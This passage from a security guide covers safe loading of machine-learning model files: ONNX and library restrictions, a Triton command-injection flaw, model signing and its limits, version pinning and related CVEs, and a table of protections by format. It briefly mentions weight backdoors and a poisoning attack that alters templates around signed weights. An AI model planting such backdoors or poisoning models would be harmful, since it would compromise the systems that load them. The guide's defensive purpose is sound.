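- Reject `com.microsoft`, the domain of `EPContext` nodes. Optimised models also use it for legitimate operators, so the team can ask for the unoptimised export and let ONNX Runtime optimise it locally.
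- Register no library that came with the model, and never take a library's path from the model's configuration.
- Refuse external data. A 240 MB model is far below protobuf's 2 GB limit, so it has no need for separate weights files.
- Keep the model in a read-only folder, and run the server as a user who can read little else.
- Limit the time and memory for creating a session as well as for predictions.

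Users of the service should not be able to load models or change model settings. Ventuzelo and Benazzouz found that NVIDIA's Triton, a server that runs ONNX, PyTorch and other models, inserted a model's name into a system command without checking it, so anyone who could send a request to load a model could run commands on the server. NVIDIA fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-23316, in September 2025. The attack did not use the model's weights or graph, so inspecting them would not have helped.

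### What hashes and signatures show

A matching hash shows that the team has the file the publisher described. A digital signature adds evidence of who approved the file. The signer creates the signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Neither the hash nor the signature shows that the file is harmless, because an attacker can hash and sign a malicious model.

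*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common standard for signing models, in which one signature file covers all of a model's files. The signature file contains a manifest, which lists the files and their hashes, and a signature over the whole manifest. To verify a model, the software checks the signature, recalculates each file's hash, and compares the results with the manifest. Signers can use their own keys, certificates, or Sigstore, a service that links a signature to an online account.

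NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. HiddenLayer, which helped develop the signing standard, reports that Google's Kaggle is adopting it too. Checking signatures is less advanced than signing. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that operators still have to arrange verification themselves when a server downloads a model. The closest existing tool automatically adds a check before a model server starts, but only for servers the operator has labelled.

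CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry coalition, recommends verifying a model immediately before loading it, and notes that an organisation may still ban pickle files that have a valid signature. Signing eliminates the risk of a distributor altering a model only if users check the signature with a key they can trust, although the guidance claims that signing eliminates this risk completely. NVIDIA's instructions tell users to download the certificate from the same service as the model, so someone who controlled that service might replace both. A team can reduce this risk by obtaining the certificate separately and keeping its own copy.

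A signature covers only the files in its manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that changes templates and wrapper code but leaves the signed weights unchanged. Signing and checking the whole bundle would prevent it, but publishers on open model hubs rarely do this.

The original signature also doesn't cover the converted file, because that file has a different hash. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) examines this problem for quantized language models, which are compressed to less precise numbers. The detector team should record the hashes of both `detector.pt` and the converted file, and sign the converted file. Kalu and Davis point out in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (2025) that a signature remains useful when files pass through mirrors or move to offline machines, where the original site's protections no longer apply.

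A signature from an unknown publisher is of little use at first. It can show that version 2 of the detector came from the same signer as version 1, but the team still has no reason to trust that signer.

### Pinned versions

Pinning a model, which means specifying an exact version instead of accepting the newest, protects the team from a silent replacement. Hinds and Kammel, in *Silent Injection*, examined 1,668 open-source projects that use Transformers and found that 99% were configured in a way that left them open to such a replacement.

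Pinning a software version can keep a flaw that a later release fixes, as happened in vLLM with CVE-2025-32434. vLLM's developers had responded to an earlier malicious-model flaw by setting `weights_only=True`, but vLLM's requirements file installed PyTorch 2.5.1, where that setting was not enough. OSV's *GHSA-ggpf-24jw-3fcw* (2025) lists vLLM 0.8.0 as the first fixed version.

Operating systems can have the same effect. In June 2026, Debian's page for CVE-2026-24747, the memory flaw, still listed the PyTorch packages in two Debian releases as vulnerable. Those packages were based on versions 1.13.1 and 2.6.0, while the fix is in 2.10.0.

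Trail of Bits noted in its audit of safetensors that most of the library's Python dependencies had no minimum version, so an installer could choose an old, vulnerable one. The team should pin exact versions for each release of its service, compare them regularly with published advisories, and update a pin when a fix appears.

### The least protection that suffices

PyTorch's security policy notes that trust in a model "is not binary", and the right protection depends on the source as well as the format. The table assumes current software and a model that handles no especially sensitive data:

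| Format | Source | Least protection that suffices | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| safetensors, with the architecture from a trusted library | Unknown | An ordinary process, plus tests of the model's behaviour | The file has no instructions to run, but its weights may have a backdoor |
| safetensors, with the publisher's Python code | Unknown | A full review of the code, or a virtual machine | The code can do anything Python can do |
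| PyTorch state dict | Unknown | `weights_only=True` in a disposable container, then conversion to safetensors | The setting limits function calls, but memory errors remain possible |
| Pickle of a whole model | Unknown | Conversion in a disposable virtual machine | Loading can run any installed Python code |
| TorchScript | Unknown | Extraction without loading; otherwise a virtual machine for conversion or permanent use | The program can read and write files, both at load time and later |
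| PT2 with compiled code | Unknown | A request for an uncompiled version; otherwise a permanent virtual machine | The team can't realistically review machine code |
| ONNX with standard operators and no external data | Unknown | A container with no credentials or outgoing network | An attacker needs a defect in the runtime |
| ONNX with its own operator library | Unknown | Refusal of the library; otherwise a permanent virtual machine | The library is machine code that runs with the process's permissions |
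| TensorFlow SavedModel | Unknown | A permanent virtual machine | The graph can read and write files, and Digregorio and colleagues note that TensorFlow's developers call it insecure for untrusted models |
| Any executable format | A publisher the team already trusts to supply software | A signature check on every file just before loading, and a service account with few permissions | The team relies on the publisher, whose key or build system an attacker might still compromise |
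| Any executable format | The team's own training system | A comparison with the hash recorded at training | The team wrote the program, so the main risk is later tampering |
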